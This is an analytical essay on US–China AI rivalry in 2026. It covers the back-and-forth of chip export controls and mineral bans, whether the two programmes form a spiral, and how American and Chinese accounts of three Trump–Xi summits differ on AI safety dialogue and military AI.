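Zhang thinks Chinese observers often go wrong by looking for hidden motives. Political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot against China, and often miss that Americans sincerely hold their beliefs and that people who share those beliefs quarrel with each other. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese acquaintance in the AI world that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to dominate AI because he prefers democracy to authoritarian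 rule. The acquaintance was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

This is close to Jervis's observation that leaders see the other side as more united and calculating than it is. But correcting the mistake might not calm anyone, because a company that exaggerates a threat to make money might stop when doing so is no longer profitable, whereas one that sincerely believes China must not lead will carry on. Zhang reports that Chinese technologists, who until recently thought they shared their American colleagues' ideals, have become furious as they discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

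Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who felt he had to join the "cruel arms race", compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. American scientists justified the Manhattan Project by the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and most of them kept working after they learned that he wouldn't.

Liu's post gives two reasons for carrying on. The first is that slowing down would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would keep improving and end his career anyway. He writes as if everybody were destroying themselves, which suggests that he would prefer a general halt, as a player in a stag hunt would. The second reason is that everyone should have cheap access to the most advanced AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. A pause wouldn't advance that aim, so a promise by American companies to slow down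 might not satisfy him. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and state-owned media covered the post sympathetically, but DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it.

Chinese concern about AI clearly grew during 2026, but much of it was about what other people might do with AI. Fear that an American cyber tool will be used against Chinese networks is a reason to want both rules and an equally good tool, and Lee expects Beijing to pursue both. Only a fear of AI that nobody can control gives China a reason to value restraint whoever is ahead. *Qiushi* expressed that fear in its November warning about an intelligence explosion.

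### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, and to abuse human rights. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its hegemony in science and technology.

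The two explanations are compatible, because a measure that denies chips to an army also denies them to everyone else. Sullivan's speech three weeks earlier made the broader reading hard to dismiss. These were the main moves that followed:

| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to July 2023 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Complains to the World Trade Organization, bars the American chipmaker Micron from key infrastructure, and requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
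| October 2023 | Extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to get around them | Three days later, announces licences for graphite exports |
| December 2024 | Adds advanced memory chips and about 140 companies | The next day, bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| September to October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces sweeping controls on rare earths, which electronics and weapons need |
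| Late October 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule | Suspends the new rare-earth controls |
| By May 2026 | Approves sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Holds up the purchases |

Trump and Xi agreed to the suspensions at a meeting in Busan, South Korea. They could do so without thinking better of each other, because each country had found that the other could cut off something it needed. Continued escalation would therefore hurt both more than before, which lowered T in the payoffs used here. Paul Triolo, another of the specialists in DigiChina's collection, says that both governments have gone too far in using supply chains as weapons, and warns of a cycle in which every control invites retaliation.

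In November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

### A spiral, or two programmes that would have gone ahead anyway?

Edemilson Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, describes a technological security dilemma in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. The cycle can escalate even if neither side wants it to. The article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a state-run weekly, so the argument is at least acceptable in Beijing.

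Chinese commentators widely agree that more American controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times reported before the September summit. That may be true, but China would also want Washington to believe it if the controls were hurting.

The alternative is that China would have built its own chips and models whatever America did. The Chinese state had been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014, eight years before the controls, though earlier American measures against Chinese companies such as Huawei had also given it reasons to worry. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"; Yu, 2026), in the May 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, gives mostly domestic reasons for pursuing AI, including new industries, better lives and national rejuvenation. Yu, who heads a government research institute, also mentions "winning strategic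 initiative". *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI to a long tradition of using science to develop the country and strengthen the state.

Both explanations can be partly right. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races by assuming that each side's effort is a fixed amount plus some fraction of its rival's effort. Suppose A and B both have an effort of 100. B might have a fixed effort of 60 and add 0.4 for every unit of A's, or have a fixed effort of 90 and add only 0.1. An observer who sees only that both efforts are 100 can't tell which. The observer learns most when one side eases off. If A cuts its effort to 80, B's falls to 92 in the first case but only to 98 in the second.

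If China was building its own chips mainly because it couldn't buy American ones, it should have bought the H200 eagerly when Washington allowed it. Instead, Lee reports, Beijing deliberately delayed purchases while officials argued about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but the country's security hawks opposed buying them. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders".

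This looks like evidence for a programme with its own momentum, but it also fits a spiral. A government that has been cut off once may expect it to happen again, and an offer to sell chips doesn't bind the next administration or even the current one. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained sales of an earlier chip by saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. Anyone in Beijing who remembered that remark could have seen the H200 as part of the same plan. The new restrictions in November then gave the hawks another argument.

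China sought the lead in batteries, an industry America didn't try to hold back. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's collection that Chinese companies dominate the best battery technologies and that the United States can't catch up in the foreseeable future. China would probably have sought the lead in AI and chips without an American embargo too, though the comparison is rough because batteries have less military value.

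The table shows that China's controls on minerals followed American measures by days, and that China suspended the most sweeping ones when America suspended its own, so they were almost certainly reactions. The chip programme has run for years through both tighter and looser American policy, so it looks more like something China would have done anyway, though American controls probably sped it up and gave it a captive market. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to both the constraints on its industry and Beijing's own policy.

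Internal Chinese documents from before and after October 2022 would be better evidence if they showed how officials justified chip spending to one another. If the justification changed from growth to survival, the controls mattered a great deal. A long and believable relaxation of the controls would also be informative, but Washington hasn't tried one.

The American programme, too, may be only partly a response to China. Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead doesn't depend on anything China does, and the American companies would still be racing each other if China stopped. Several rounds of export controls were a response to Chinese behaviour, but mostly to Chinese companies getting around the previous round.

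Each side's beliefs about the other are the clearest sign of a spiral. Chinese observers see each new US control as more proof of containment, while Americans take China's bans on mineral exports as evidence that it will use any dependence as a weapon. Those beliefs could keep hardening even if neither country's chip or AI spending depended much on the other's.

### The same meetings in two sets of records

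Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. If the two governments' views were converging, their accounts of the meetings should have become more alike.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gives the American account of the Beijing summit in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carries a Chinese foreign ministry statement. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published a list of results. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese list. Bessent gave an American account of the Shenzhen meeting on television, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military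 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account.

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May: AI | No mention | The leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September: name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; both leaders agreed to use the term | "AI Dialogue"; no mention of an agreed term |
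| Washington, September: purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Washington, September: next exchange | By November | In November |
| Washington, September: incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November: military AI | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | No mention |
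| Shenzhen, November: safety in general | An agreement on military use that includes "other safeguards" | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November: competition | American companies must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models | Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" |

The White House probably didn't mention AI safety in May because it wanted to advertise other results. DigiChina's specialists were already discussing a possible AI safety protocol, so China hadn't invented the subject. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, found the same pattern in the rest of the two governments' accounts. The White House listed aircraft orders and farm sales, while China set out principles for the relationship. Both governments said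 they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu thinks Washington meant competition calm enough to do business in, while Beijing also meant respect for its core interests, including Taiwan.

The September lists are much closer, and their passages on AI are almost identical apart from the name of the technology, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. The disagreement over the name is less important than it sounds, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about machines far more capable than people. In November, Xinhua used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

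Neither list defines an incident. Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would justify using the system or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

The American and Chinese accounts differed again in November. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, but Xinhua left it out. China may have thought that Xi's general statement about human control covered it, or it may not have wanted to confirm a commitment for its armed forces. Bessent also described the commitment inconsistently, saying both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major" military actions. The second version would not rule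 out autonomous weapons in smaller actions.

Even the weaker version goes further than earlier agreements. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control nuclear weapons. Five months before Bessent's announcement, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao made a similar proposal in the Tsinghua report, to extend that principle to other strategic weapons.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety in Shenzhen, but said Trump and Xi didn't discuss a definition of superintelligence. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent, as Reuters quoted him, mentioned "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance also reported an agreement to maintain the trade truce, which Reuters described as still unsettled, so its report is weak evidence of a separate deal on guardrails. The phrase may just be a looser description of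 the military understanding.

### What each leader says the other wants

On 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "That is China's position also." The same day, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

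This is a rare case in which a leader publicly stated both his own preference and the one he attributed to his rival, and the rival then contradicted him. Trump may have misunderstood Xi, or he may have known that Chinese officials were less keen on limits in private. He may also have found it useful to pretend that both sides agreed. Xi risked little by saying what he did while Trump was sure to refuse, so his statement isn't evidence that China would have held back.

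American officials were also saying different things at the same time. The two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI under Trump, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's public refusals. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 2 October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

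EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules for AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety. These positions don't directly conflict, because two countries can agree on safeguards without creating a global regulator. But a Chinese official trying to work out what America wants from AI would have found support for almost any answer in the US government's statements that autumn.

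People in both countries also took the other country's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) describes an American camp that expects progress only if the Chinese are desperate. In Jervis's deterrence model, concessions likewise signal weakness and encourage the other side to push harder. If both governments thought this way, an offer of restraint from either could make the other more confident of winning.

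### Sceptics and optimists

Ahead of the Washington summit, Palmer (2026) argued in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* that the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about AI and how to regulate it. Singer accepts that the countries can't yet agree on AI's most serious risks, but thinks they can cooperate without trust or consensus. A model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Both could be right, because Palmer's objection applies mainly to agreements that depend on a shared view of the danger.

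Chinese scholars were fairly hopeful after the May summit. Fudan University (2026) assessed the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising. According to another commentary from Fudan University, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate talks on AI, which will probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. Trade negotiators meet often, which should keep the dialogue going. But if AI safety becomes part of a bargain over chips, it will be harder for either side to believe that the other's safety concerns are sincere.

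The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel could be the most useful result. Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake an AI system's failure for a hostile act, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this kind of misreading can trap two peaceful countries in conflict. The channel would let one side explain what had happened before the other responded, but neither would learn from it whether the other would race if its rival held back.

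None of the three meetings produced a limit on how fast either country develops AI. The understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI, and a country could keep to it while developing AI as fast as possible. The agreements therefore required neither side to give up much, and a government with prisoner's-dilemma preferences would have signed them as readily as one with stag-hunt preferences.

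The two governments came somewhat closer in how they talked about the dangers of AI. In May the White House left AI out of its account, but by November both governments were publicly saying that people should stay in control of it, at least in some uses. Their views of each other's aims changed much less. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent also defended the new chip restrictions and said America had to stay ahead.

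News since the Shenzhen meeting has been mixed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the détente. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. On 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks mentions the second round of the AI dialogue, which was due that month. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January.
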